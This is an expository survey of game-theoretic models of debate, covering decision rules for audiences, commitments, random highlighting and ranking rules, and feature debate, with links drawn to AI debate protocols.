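Glazer and Rubinstein tested the idea on students at Tel Aviv University. In one question, two people argue over which of two television channels is better, and an expert has written a report on each weekday's programmes. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, which favours channel A. The student has Wednesday's and Thursday's reports, which both favour channel B, but has time to quote only one. Although the two reports are equally good evidence, 69% of the 58 students chose Wednesday's. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that replying with Thursday's report would amount to admitting that Wednesday's was unfavourable.

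In another question, the opponent shows that education has declined in Bangkok, and the student can reply by showing that it has improved in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group chose Brussels. Some students may have thought that neighbouring cities have similar schools, which is why Glazer and Rubinstein added the question about weekdays.

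These surveys are small, and respondents said which reply they would use, not which reply changed their mind. The results suggest that people expect audiences to notice what a debater skips, but they don't show that an audience would work out the probabilities in the table. The best rule for the five facts also has no simple description that an ordinary audience could be expected to know.

In ordinary conversation, people also read more into a remark than its words. The philosopher Paul Grice explained these inferences by the assumption that speakers are trying to cooperate. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that this assumption makes no sense in a debate, where the listener has to allow for attempts at manipulation. A debate audience can still draw inferences from silence, because a debater who wants to win would have used a better reply if it had one.

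### Holding debaters to what they said

Glazer and Rubinstein mention an error-free scheme for the five-fact example. Debater 1 lists three facts that it says favour side 1, and debater 2 wins by disproving any one of them. The scheme works only if debater 1 cannot change the list. In the state (1,1,2,2,2), debater 1 might list facts 1, 2 and 3. If debater 2 disproves fact 3, and debater 1 may then replace it with fact 4 and later with fact 5, debater 2 has to prove three facts, which is a full majority, so the scheme no longer saves any proofs.

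Rules that prevent this have a long history in logic and computer science. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviewed systems in which each participant has a public list of *commitments*. What he calls *effect rules* state how each kind of move changes the list:

- Claiming something adds it to the speaker's commitments.
- Conceding the opponent's claim adds that claim to the speaker's commitments.
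- Giving reasons for a claim adds those reasons.
- Retracting a claim removes it.
- Asking "why?" changes nothing.

In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe, and when Olga asks why, he says that it has an airbag. He now has two commitments. Olga concedes the airbag but denies that the car is safe, citing newspaper reports of airbags that expanded without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers reported this, which adds a third commitment, but replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then points to the car's high top speed, and Paul retracts his original claim. This retraction, unlike his concession about the newspapers, loses him the debate, because a participant can win only while still holding their original position.

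Commitments record what somebody has said in public, not what they believe. A guilty defendant can maintain his innocence throughout a trial. For the same reason, a listener can keep track of a speaker's commitments without sharing them. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred says that he saw a squirrel on the roof. His neighbour Barney doubts it, but he can still hold Fred to his claim.

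Kovařík and Carey consider this idea for debates between AI systems. Their main model allows only claims about single features of the world, and they think richer claims may be critical to making debate work. Suppose two debaters disagree over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. Debater 1 says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. Debater 2 replies that the patch is a collar on a white cat. The debaters argue over smaller and smaller details until one of them contradicts its own answer or something it said earlier, or makes a claim about a single pixel that the judge can check.

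Kovařík and Carey expect consistency to help whoever describes the world accurately, because a true description can't contradict itself. But a well-prepared false description can also be consistent. In the five-fact example, a debater could give a false list of three facts and stick to it, and nobody could tell it was false without a proof. Commitments make a lie easier to expose only if the argument eventually reaches something the audience can check.

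### Forgetting, misunderstanding and different starting points

All these rules assume an audience that remembers everything. If it remembers only the last proof it heard, debater 2 can gain simply by speaking last. For example, if debater 1 has proved fact 1 and debater 2 has answered with fact 3, a literal audience would put side 1 at 5/16 when it should be at 1/2.

They also assume that everybody agrees on what has been established. Stalnaker calls a conversation *defective* when the parties take different things for granted, as when Alice looks at Bob's baby daughter and asks how old "he" is. A claim can become shared without anybody asserting it. If Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to fetch her sister from the airport, Bob will normally accept that she has a sister. A debater can exploit this by referring to "the witness's change of story" before anyone has shown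 that the story changed. The opponent must then either use time to object or leave the claim unchallenged.

The assumption of a known starting belief, or *prior*, matters at least as much. In the five-fact example, a literal audience that thought each fact had a 70% chance of favouring side 1, instead of 50%, would put side 1 at 78% after hearing facts 1 and 3. If it thought the chance was 30%, it would put side 1 at 22%. This 56-point gap is larger than the 25-point gap between literal updating (50%) and strategic updating (75%).

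Real audiences hold different beliefs before a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges to choose between two statements about a little-known technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, and those who were less confident at the start benefited more. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, both started at about 85%. After the debates GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall could have been chance. A model of debate that gives every audience the same prior and the same way of updating can't produce these differences.

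### Agreeing on the background first

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, argue that when people start from different assumptions, a persuader should first narrow those differences and only then present evidence. Their model has three parts: some evidence, a background belief that the evidence bears on, and the conclusion in dispute. Two people who hear a witness, for example, may disagree about whether the witness is reliable. Their disagreement about the conclusion is then:

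gap on conclusion = [P(conclusion | reliable) − P(conclusion | unreliable)] × gap on reliability

If the conclusion has probability 0.9 when the witness is reliable and 0.3 when the witness is unreliable, the bracket equals 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Two people who put the witness's reliability at 0.9 and 0.4 after hearing the evidence will then differ by 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.3 on the conclusion.

Two people whose prior beliefs about a witness's reliability are closer together can still end up further apart than another pair who see the same evidence. Freeborn and colleagues therefore claim too much when they add that narrowing the gap in priors guarantees a proportional narrowing of the final disagreement, whatever the evidence. If the evidence is nine times as likely when the witness is reliable as when the witness is not, two people who start at 0.9 and 0.5 end at about 0.99 and 0.90, while two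 who start at 0.2 and 0.1 end at about 0.69 and 0.50. However, if one person's prior stays fixed and the other's moves towards it before they see the evidence, their final beliefs will be closer.

The model also can't fully explain its main example, the 2018 Senate hearing on Christine Blasey Ford's accusation against Brett Kavanaugh. After the hearing, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. In the three-part model, the same evidence always moves both people in the same direction. For evidence to push them in opposite directions, the model needs more background beliefs, as in the earlier work that Freeborn and colleagues build on.

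The data come from 3,051 debates on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes their mind. A language model sorted the replies by rhetorical strategy, and a regression estimated how each strategy was related to winning an award. Conceding a point had the largest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Direct challenges had a negative coefficient (−0.37), and so did logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16).

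This weakly supports the idea that agreement on the background makes evidence more persuasive. People checked only a sample of 200 replies, and the regression didn't control for topic or reply length. Concessions may be more common on topics where people change their minds easily. The award also comes from the opponent rather than a third party listening to both sides, so a concession that wins over a Reddit poster might lose a debate before an audience.

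Concessions can help an audience even when persuasion plays no part. Glazer and Rubinstein mention as a curiosity that a rule can give the right verdict in every state of the five-fact example if debater 1 is allowed to open by conceding a fact instead of proving one.

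## Which rule should an audience follow when it can hear only two arguments?

In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the audience hears only two proofs but can choose who gives them. One debater may give both, the debaters may give one each simultaneously, or one may speak first and the other answer. For each arrangement, they looked for the decision rule that gets the fewest of the 32 states wrong. They used five facts because three would be too easy, since two proofs from one debater would already establish a majority.

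### One debater gives both proofs

Suppose only debater 1 speaks. If the audience accepts any two proofs, side 1 wins whenever at least two facts are in its favor, so the verdict is wrong in all ten states where side 1 has exactly two. The best rule divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and decides for side 1 only if both proofs come from the same group.

Any three facts include two from the same group, so side 1 never loses when it is right. It wins wrongly in only four states, where it has exactly two facts and both are from the same group: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

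In their later paper on single speakers, Glazer and Rubinstein gave a short proof that the minimum is four errors. Take the state in which only facts 1, 2 and 3 favour side 1. If the audience accepts none of the three pairs that debater 1 can prove, it gets this state wrong. If it accepts one of them, say facts 1 and 2, it errs in the state where only those two facts favour side 1. Each of the ten states where side 1 has exactly three facts forces an error in this way. An error in a two-fact state can account for at most three of the ten, because there are only three ways to add a third fact. Three errors therefore account for at most nine, so the audience must make at least four, even if it can toss coins.

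### Both debaters speak at once

If the debaters speak simultaneously, the audience can use the neighbour rule, which makes five errors on average.

Glazer and Rubinstein concluded that no simultaneous rule could beat five, but their proof contains a counting slip. It starts from the 20 states in which the facts split three to two. Each of these costs half an error unless one debater has a fact that beats everything the other could name. If the wrong side has such a fact, the state should cost one error, but the proof charges one and a half. With the correct charge, the minimum is 4.5. The following rule achieves it:

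- Fact 1 wins for debater 1 against fact 3 or 4.
- Fact 2 wins against fact 1 or 4.
- Fact 3 wins against fact 2, 4 or 5.
- Fact 4 wins against fact 1, 3 or 5.
- Fact 5 never wins.

This rule always gives the wrong verdict in three states and gives it half the time in another three. The correction doesn't change which protocol is best, because the audience can reduce the errors to three by letting one debater answer the other.

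### One debater answers the other

Now debater 1 proves a fact, and debater 2 hears it before proving one in reply. The table gives Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule. The last column follows from the second column, because debater 1 wins with an opening fact only if every fact that could defeat it favours side 1.

| Debater 1 proves | Debater 2 wins by proving | Debater 1 wins with this opening if these facts favour side 1 |
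|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Under this rule, proving fact 1 amounts to claiming that facts 1 and 2 both favour side 1, and debater 2 can refute the claim only with fact 2. The rule makes two errors in favour of side 1, in (1,1,2,2,2) and (2,2,1,1,2), where only two facts favour side 1 but they are the two it needs to win. It makes one error against side 1, in (1,2,1,2,1), where debater 2 can answer any opening by debater 1 with fact 2 or fact 4.

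Treating the last column as five tests, one for each opening, helps show why three is the minimum. Side 1 wins if it passes any of them. A test that required only one fact would cause five errors by itself, because side 1 would win with that fact alone or with that fact and any one other. A test that requires two facts causes one error, but it also lets side 1 win in three of the ten states where it has exactly three facts. A test that requires three facts causes no error but lets side 1 win in only one of those ten states.

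The audience has to balance the two kinds of test, because a two-fact test covers more states than a three-fact test but also causes an error. Five three-fact tests cover at most five of the ten states, which leaves at least five errors. One two-fact test and four three-fact tests cover at most seven states, so there are at least four errors, three from uncovered states and one from the two-fact test. Two two-fact tests and three three-fact tests cover at most nine states, so there are at least three errors, one from an uncovered state and two from the two-fact tests. Three or more two-fact tests cause at least three errors by themselves.

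The best rule isn't unique. If the audience no longer accepts fact 4 as an answer to fact 5, side 1 correctly wins in (1,2,1,2,1) but also wins in (1,2,2,2,1), where it should lose. The number of errors is still three, but all of them now favour side 1.

Debater 2 has the advantage of hearing debater 1's fact before replying, and the rule compensates for this. According to the list of winning pairs in the blog post *More on Glazer and Rubinstein on debates* (2011), debater 2 wins only 8 of the 20 possible exchanges.

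### The debate consistency principle

It seems natural that if one fact beats another, it should do so whichever debater speaks first. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *debate consistency principle*. In their expository note, they use a strict form of it, which requires that for any two facts, exactly one is a winning answer to the other.

Their best rule breaks this principle. If debater 1 proves fact 1 and debater 2 answers with fact 3, debater 1 wins, and he still wins if they swap facts. Debater 1 also wins in either order with facts 1 and 4, and with facts 3 and 5. With facts 4 and 5, debater 2 wins in either order.

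Every optimal rule breaks the principle. Five facts make ten pairs, and a consistent rule needs one winning answer for each pair. But a two-fact test allows only one winning answer, and a three-fact test allows two. An optimal rule has at least two two-fact tests and no test of more than three facts, so it has at most eight winning answers. In at least two pairs, therefore, neither fact is a winning answer to the other.

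With a consistent rule, the audience would make two more errors. One such rule arranges the facts in a circle and requires debater 2 to answer with one of the next two facts clockwise. It gets five states wrong, all against side 1, and no rule that obeys the strict principle does better.

### Is it a fallacy to prefer one answer to another?

The five facts are independent and carry equal weight, but a listener may still find fact 2 a good answer to fact 1 and fact 3 a poor one. Glazer and Rubinstein argue that this isn't necessarily a rhetorical fallacy, because a listener who can hear only two arguments may do best by following such a rule.

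Their student surveys about television reports and cities suggest that people do find some replies more persuasive than others even when the evidence is equally good. The expository note adds a question about a band. Michael says that the band is good and praises the musician on the far left. The student can reply that the second musician from the left was terrible or that the fourth was. About 66% thought the first reply more persuasive.

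In all of these cases the favoured answer was the one closest to the opponent's point. The best rule for the five facts doesn't follow this pattern, since fact 2 is a winning answer to fact 4 but fact 3, which is closer, isn't. The surveys therefore support the idea that an answer's strength depends on what it answers, but they don't suggest that people follow the best rule. The theorem also doesn't justify every listener who prefers a close answer. If debaters don't expect the audience to care about closeness, the audience can't learn anything from a distant answer about the facts they skipped.

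### Would the audience keep to these rules?

So far the audience has announced its rule and kept to it, but with one speaker it would follow the two-group rule even without a promise. Suppose debater 1 proves facts 1 and 4. Taken literally, this gives side 1 a 7/8 chance of being right, because it needs only one of the other three facts. But debater 1 would have proved two facts from the same group if it could. A mixed pair therefore shows that debater 1 has no third fact, so the audience decides for side 2.

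If debater 1 does have a pair from one group, suppose it proves the first pair it has in the order 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 4 and 5. Side 1 is right with probability 7/8 if that pair is 1 and 2, and 3/4 if it is any of the others, so the audience decides for side 1, as the rule requires.

Glazer and Rubinstein found that their best rule for an exchange can also survive without commitment. Suppose debater 1 opens with fact 2 and debater 2 answers with fact 5. The audience can work out every other fact:

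- Fact 1 favours side 2, because debater 1 would otherwise have opened with fact 1 and won.
- Fact 3 favours side 1, because debater 2 uses the first winning answer it has, and fact 3 comes before fact 5.
- Fact 4 favours side 2, because debater 1 would otherwise have opened with fact 3 and won.

Side 2 has three facts, so the audience is happy to decide for it.

Bayes' rule doesn't tell the audience what to believe after one exchange, in which debater 1 opens with fact 3 and debater 2 answers with fact 5, which isn't a winning answer. Debater 1 would have opened with fact 1 if facts 1 and 2 both favoured debater 1, so at least one of them must favour debater 2. But when debater 2 has no winning answer, it is supposed to name the first fact in its favour, so naming fact 5 implies that neither fact 1 nor fact 2 favours debater 2. No state fits both inferences.

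Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the audience then believes facts 1, 2 and 3 all favour side 1, and decides for side 1. If the audience decided for side 2 instead, debater 2 could win with fact 5 in (1,2,1,1,2), even though side 1 is right.

No general theorem covers this case. Glazer and Rubinstein's proof that an audience would follow every optimal rule even without committing to it applies only to a single speaker. Ben-Porath and colleagues allow several parties, but they assume that the parties' private information is independent and that each can present all its evidence. Neither assumption holds here, because both debaters know the same five facts and each can prove only one. Announcing the rule is also still useful, because the same game has the equilibrium with seven errors.

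### What changes if debaters can do more

The remaining errors occur because debater 1 has only five possible openings. Side 1 can have exactly three facts in ten ways, and to avoid all errors the audience would need a separate test for each, because any test that requires fewer facts lets side 1 win when it shouldn't. Glazer and Rubinstein report that the minimum is still three errors even when the first proof determines which debater gives the second.

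This explains why the audience makes no errors when debater 1 may list three facts for debater 2 to disprove. There are ten possible lists, one for each test. Some AI debate protocols also have one debater set out claims for the other to attack.

The error-free protocol with concessions keeps the ban on unproved claims but lets debater 1 prove a fact against itself. With five facts to prove or concede, it again has ten openings, although in any given state it can use only five of them. The rule places the facts on a circle:

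- If debater 1 proves a fact in its own favour, debater 2 must answer with one of the next two facts clockwise.
- If debater 1 concedes a fact, debater 2 must answer with the fact just before it or one of the two just after it.

The first part is the consistent rule with five errors, and the concessions correct all five. In the state (1,1,2,1,2), for example, debater 1 loses if it proves fact 1 or 2, because debater 2 can answer with fact 3. It also loses if it proves fact 4, because debater 2 can answer with fact 5. But if debater 1 concedes fact 5, debater 2 must prove fact 4, 1 or 2. All three favour side 1, so debater 1 wins.

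If only two facts favour side 1, debater 1 cannot win by conceding, because every concession requires three other facts to favour side 1. The audience still sees only two facts, as it did under the rule with three errors, so the improvement comes entirely from letting debater 1 reveal a fact that looks bad for its own side.

### Rules that people can state

Nobody would use the best table in a real argument unless they had memorised it. Glazer and Rubinstein asked in their expository note how well an audience can do if its rule must use ordinary relations between the facts. They picture the facts as five people. The table below gives the best exchange rule they found for each set of terms.

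| Terms the rule can use | What debater 2 must answer with | States decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Each person by name | The facts in the table above | 3 |
| Neighbours in a line | A neighbour | 5 |
| Two couples and a single person | The partner of a married person | 6 |
| Two groups, of three and two | Someone from the same group | 7 |
| A ranking | Someone ranked higher | 10 |

The ranking does so badly because no one can outrank the person at the top. Debater 1 wins if that person favours Debater 1 and loses otherwise, so the views of the other four people don't affect the result.

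The ranking of the protocols reverses when the rules rely only on the two groups. A debate in which the reply must come from the same group as the first argument gets seven states wrong, while the single-speaker rule based on the same groups gets only four wrong. Hearing both debaters is therefore better only if the rule is precise enough to make use of the reply. An audience that can only require debaters to answer like with like would do better to hear two arguments from one side.

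### More than five facts

In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet began to extend the example to any number of facts and proofs, with only one debater speaking. They started with two rules that are easy to state.

Under the first rule, the audience accepts any proofs, as long as there are enough of them. Side 1 never loses when it is right, but it wins too often when it is wrong unless the number required is close to a majority. With 21 facts, an audience that accepts any ten, one short of a majority, is still wrong about 17% of the time.

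Under the second rule, the audience demands particular facts. Demanding more of them doesn't help, because a debater with a majority may still lack one of them. In the five-fact example, an audience gets ten states wrong if it demands fact 1, ten if it demands facts 1 and 2, and 12 if it demands facts 1, 2 and 3.

Other rules, such as the two-group rule, fall between these extremes and accept some sets of facts but reject others. Chevaleyre and Maudet couldn't find useful bounds on how well such rules perform. Based on limited simulations with 21 facts, they suspected that an audience asking for a given number of proofs from one group should divide the facts into many small groups. They left exchanges between two debaters for later work, so they didn't settle whether an answer from the other side is still worth more than a second proof from the same side when there are many facts.

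## Can the audience tell which side has more evidence from a small sample?

Heckett and Conitzer studied two-sided debates with many facts, in which both debaters submit their evidence at the same time. In one example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have more often coincided with higher or lower economic productivity. Two economists know the whole historical record; one wants a higher minimum wage and the other doesn't. The politician recognises 200 historical periods, such as "USA, 1980-2000", and believes that 40 of them contain an increase. One economist has 32 of those 40 examples in their favour and the other has eight. The politician starts with even odds on which economist has the 32.

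The politician has time to check only four examples from each economist, and an economist who submits a false one loses at once. Both can easily find four true examples, so an audience that updates literally stays at its prior of 1/2.

But the economist with 32 examples has more choice about which four to submit, and the politician can reward that by announcing a rule in advance. For instance, the politician could promise to favour examples from countries with seven letters in their name. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but if each example has a one-in-ten chance of qualifying, the economist with 32 has a 97% chance of finding at least one, and the economist with eight has a 57% chance.

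### Highlighting

A much more accurate rule treats each set of four examples, called a bundle here, as a single move. There are about 65 million possible bundles of the 200 periods. The economist with 32 examples can submit 35,960 of them, and the economist with 8 can submit only 70, so an advantage of four to one in examples becomes about 514 to one in bundles.

Before the debate, the politician draws a rule at random:

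- For each economist separately, the politician highlights each of the 65 million bundles with probability 0.45%.
- A highlighted bundle beats one that isn't highlighted.
- For every pair of highlighted bundles, one from each economist, the politician tosses a coin in advance and writes down the winner.
- If neither economist submits a highlighted bundle, each wins with probability 1/2.

The politician publishes all this, and the economists submit their bundles simultaneously.

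The better-supplied economist will have about 162 highlighted bundles to choose from. The other will have 0.3 on average. Usually it will have none, and then any of the 162 wins. If the weaker side has one, each of the 162 beats it with probability 1/2, so they all fail with probability 1/2¹⁶². If it has two, a given bundle beats both with probability 1/4, and all 162 fail with probability (3/4)¹⁶², which is still negligible. The weaker side has a real chance only if it has five or more.

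| Highlighted bundles the weaker side has | How often this happens | Chance that the better-supplied side has no sure winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | Negligible |
| 1 | 23% | Negligible |
| 2 or 3 | 4% | Negligible |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.6% |
| 6 or more | 0.0001% | 9% |

Together these give an error rate of at most about one in five million. Heckett and Conitzer's general theorem uses looser estimates and gives an upper limit of 0.0035% on the error rate, which is why they describe the accuracy as "at least 99.99%".

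Heckett and Conitzer also proved that, as the ratio *r* of available moves grows, the lowest possible error falls faster than 1/*r*, 1/*r*², or one over any other power of *r*. The weaker side needs roughly log₂ *r* highlighted moves to have a real chance, but the audience can highlight so few moves that the weaker side gets no more than one on average. The probability that it gets enough shrinks extremely fast as *r* grows. This result is about large ratios, though. When *r* is 514, the simple formula behind it still allows an error of 3.8%, and Heckett and Conitzer had to tune several parameters to get down to 0.0035%.

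### When debaters don't know each other's evidence

The highlighting rule works this well only if the better-supplied economist knows which bundles the opponent has. Otherwise the better-supplied economist can't tell which of the 162 to submit and wins only about half the time when the opponent has a highlighted bundle, which raises the error rate to about 14%.

For this case, Heckett and Conitzer use a *random ranking*. The audience puts both debaters' possible moves in one random order and decides for whoever submits the higher-ranked move. Each debater's dominant strategy is to submit their highest-ranked move, so neither needs to know anything about the other. The weaker side wins only if the highest-ranked move overall is one of its own. With 70 bundles against 35,960, the chance is 70/36,030, or about 0.19%.

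The ranking also makes it easy to see how much the size of the quota matters when one side has 32 examples and the other has eight:

| Examples required from each side | Bundles for the better-supplied side | Bundles for the weaker side | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% |

The error under random ranking falls only in proportion to 1/*r*, and Heckett and Conitzer proved that no rule can do better in general. Suppose there are 100 possible arguments. The right side always has all 100, while the wrong side has only one, chosen at random, and the right side can't see which. The wrong side can choose an argument as if it had all 100, submit it if it has it, and otherwise submit nothing. One time in 100 it has the argument, and it then does as well as an equal opponent would, winning half the time on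 average. Every rule therefore errs in at least one debate in 200 on average. Random ranking errs in one in 101, so its error rate is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

When evidence is private, giving the right side more of it can also make the verdict worse. Suppose there are three arguments called rock, paper and scissors. The wrong side has one of them at random, and the right side has only the one that beats it. If the audience judges by the usual rules of the game and penalises anyone who submits nothing, the right side always wins. But if the right side has all three arguments, it no longer knows which one to play, and the audience will reach the wrong verdict at least one time in six, whatever rule it uses. This can't happen if the debaters know each other's evidence, because the right side could then ignore the extra arguments.

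### Why leave some verdicts to chance?

In the highlighting rule, the politician tosses a coin only when neither economist has submitted a highlighted bundle. In other games, a chance verdict is part of the best rule even when both sides have strong arguments. Heckett and Conitzer prove this by adding a fourth argument, which can be called the joker, to rock, paper and scissors. The debaters know each other's evidence, and there are three kinds of state:

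- In 90% of cases, the wrong side has one of the three ordinary arguments and the right side has the one that beats it.
- In 6%, the right side has all three ordinary arguments, and the wrong side has those and the joker.
- In 4%, the right side has only the joker, and the wrong side has the three ordinary arguments.

The 90% of cases determine how the audience should judge the ordinary arguments against each other, but it still has to decide how to judge the joker. If the joker always wins, the wrong side wins all of the 6%. If the joker always loses, the wrong side wins all of the 4% and half of the 6%, because both sides then play rock, paper, scissors on equal terms, for a total of 7%. But if the audience tosses a coin whenever somebody plays the joker, the wrong side wins half of both groups, or 5%. More elaborate rules without coin tosses can't get below 5.6%.

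In a similar example, the debaters also have to randomise under the best rule. That rule has an error of 5%, while any rule that lets both debaters settle on a fixed choice has an error of at least 10%.

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that chance verdicts never help in the class of problems they studied. But their assumptions fail here, as they did in the five-fact example. The quota stops the two economists from presenting all their evidence, and their information isn't independent because both draw on the same 40 cases.

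### Why the best rule is hard to find

People who design auctions and similar procedures can often use the *revelation principle*, which is that whatever one rule can achieve, another rule can also achieve under which everyone's best choice is to report truthfully what they know. The designer then needs to consider only rules of this truthful kind. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) works out when the principle still holds if the messages a person can send depend on the truth.

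*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives a simple case in which a lender can accept exactly the applicants it wants only if some of them misrepresent themselves. Suppose loan applicants are weak, middling or strong, and each can make itself look one step better than it is, but not two. The lender wants to accept the middling and strong applicants. If it accepts those who look middling, the weak ones get in as well. If it accepts only those who look strong, the middling applicants can exaggerate and get in, but the weak ones can't.

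In a debate with verifiable claims, the available moves also depend on the state, so the audience can't restrict its search to truthful rules. Heckett and Conitzer show that this search can be very hard by proving that it is *NP-complete* to determine whether a debate has an error-free rule. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists don't expect such a method to exist.

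Checking a proposed rule is quick if the table and the states are written out in full, since each state is an ordinary zero-sum game. To show that finding an error-free rule is hard, Heckett and Conitzer translate a well-known puzzle into a debate. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. In the debate, one group of states ensures that any error-free rule chooses a value for each letter. Each state in a second group corresponds to one condition, and the right side can be sure of winning there only if the chosen values satisfy that condition. An error-free rule therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

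This is consistent with the tiny error rates above. The hard problem is determining whether the error can be exactly zero in any given debate. When one side has far more moves, the audience can get very close to zero by drawing a rule at random, without solving that problem.

### Does the side with more arguments deserve to win?

The politician has decided to go by the number of examples, so the side with more is right by definition. In other debates, the rule detects only which side has more arguments to choose from. If the wrong side has 32 arguments and the right side has eight, the highlighting rule will pick the wrong side with the same 99.99% reliability. On some questions the true side needs more arguments than the false one, as the next section shows.

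Counting examples also ignores how strong each one is. In Kovařík and Carey's debate with independent evidence, one very strong argument can outweigh several weak ones, but under the bundle rules it would count as just one example among many. Debaters could also raise their count by splitting one long period into several short ones, unless the audience fixes the list of periods beforehand, as the politician does.

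Even when the right side has more evidence, the audience will often pick the wrong side if the lead is narrow. If the economists have 22 and 18 examples instead of 32 and eight, random ranking with a quota of four is wrong 29% of the time. In the five-fact example, where each debater names one fact, random ranking would be wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for the best simultaneous rule.

### Can an audience use such a rule?

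In Heckett and Conitzer's model, the audience knows the probability of every state, but their random rules require much less knowledge. The calculation for the minimum-wage debate is the same whichever 32 periods favour one side and whichever eight favour the other, so the politician needs only a rough idea of the two totals to decide how many bundles to highlight. Random ranking doesn't require even that. But the audience should draw the rule after somebody has chosen the question, because anyone who saw the rule first could look for a question on which it fails.

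The audience also has to announce the rule and keep to it. Without an announcement, the economists wouldn't know which bundles were highlighted. Keeping to the rule should be fairly easy in this example, because if only one economist submits a highlighted bundle, that economist is almost certainly the one with 32 examples, and the politician will want to decide in their favour anyway.

Commitment is more of a problem when debaters take turns. Heckett and Conitzer's model can represent such a debate by treating each debater's complete plan as a single move. Suppose debater 1 goes left and debater 2 then does the same. Debater 2 may have planned to go left whatever happened, or to copy debater 1. The audience can't tell which, so it can't reward one plan and punish the other, as a freely chosen table might require. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds still hold under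 this restriction.

The table has about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, but the politician wouldn't have to write it out. A short computer program could generate the verdict for any pair of bundles from pseudorandom numbers. The economists could run the same program on all their bundles, because even the one with more evidence has only 35,960.

This no longer holds with larger numbers. An economist who must submit 20 examples out of 3,200 has more than 10⁵¹ possible bundles and can check only a tiny fraction of them. An opponent with 800 examples can't check all of their bundles either. If each can check a million bundles, then under random ranking each submits the best of a million random draws and wins half the time. Having more evidence no longer helps, and the side with more computing power is more likely to win.

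Debates in ordinary language have far too many possible moves to list. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how debaters could still learn to play well over many debates. It assumes that each debater has an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. An oracle alone isn't enough in general. But if it adds random noise to its calculation, the debater's total shortfall after *T* debates, compared with playing the single best move in hindsight every time, grows only as √(*T* ln *N*), where *N* is the number of possible moves. For 65 million moves, ln *N* is about 18.

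This result requires the same table of verdicts in every debate. It also leaves out the problem of learning how the audience judges, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters don't know the audience's decision rule and see only one verdict per debate, each time on a new question. In some cases, two opposed debaters never learn to give the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

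## What goes wrong when the audience runs out of patience?

On some questions, the true answer takes more arguments to establish than the false one. An inspector needs only one faulty cable to show that a bridge is unsafe, but a colleague has to go through every cable to show that it is safe. If the audience stops listening too early, the colleague loses even when the bridge is safe. Kovařík and Carey modelled this problem and worked out how large the error can get.

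### The debate game

In the general model, called the *debate game*, the designer of a debate cannot change the possible states and their probabilities, how far each answer is from the truth, or the checks the audience can make. If the question is which restaurant to visit, an answer's error could be how much the visitor would dislike the meal, and a check could be comparing two menus. The designer chooses the question, the permitted answers, the language, the order of speaking, when to stop, which check to make and how to reward the debaters.

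Both debaters see the state and the question, and each picks an answer at the same time. They then argue in turns, the audience makes one check, and the debaters receive scores that add up to zero. The higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome.

*Feature debate* is a simple form of this game. The state is a long list of features, and the question has an answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no, but a debater may give an answer in between, such as 0.7. A randomly chosen debater starts, and the two take turns until each has revealed N features. The audience updates literally, so its final belief is the average answer over the states that fit what it has heard. Each debater's score is how much closer its answer is to that belief than its opponent's.

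The debaters can reveal only true features. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because, they argue, the opponent could point out a false claim, and the audience could then check that feature and penalise the liar. But a debater may still reveal features that are irrelevant to the question.

### Which answers can a debater defend?

Once the answers are fixed, the debater with the higher answer wants to push the audience's belief up, and the other wants to push it down. The final belief can depend on who speaks last. The *low end* is the final belief when the debater pushing up speaks first and the debater pushing down speaks last. The *high end* is the final belief when the order is reversed. The low end is never above the high end, because the debater who speaks last can respond to what the other has said.

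Suppose the low end is 0.3 and the high end is 0.7. Debater 1 answers 0.6 and debater 2 answers 0.1.

- If debater 1 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.7. Debater 1 is 0.1 away and debater 2 is 0.6 away, so debater 1 scores +0.5.
- If debater 2 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.3. Debater 1 is 0.3 away and debater 2 is 0.2 away, so debater 1 scores −0.1.

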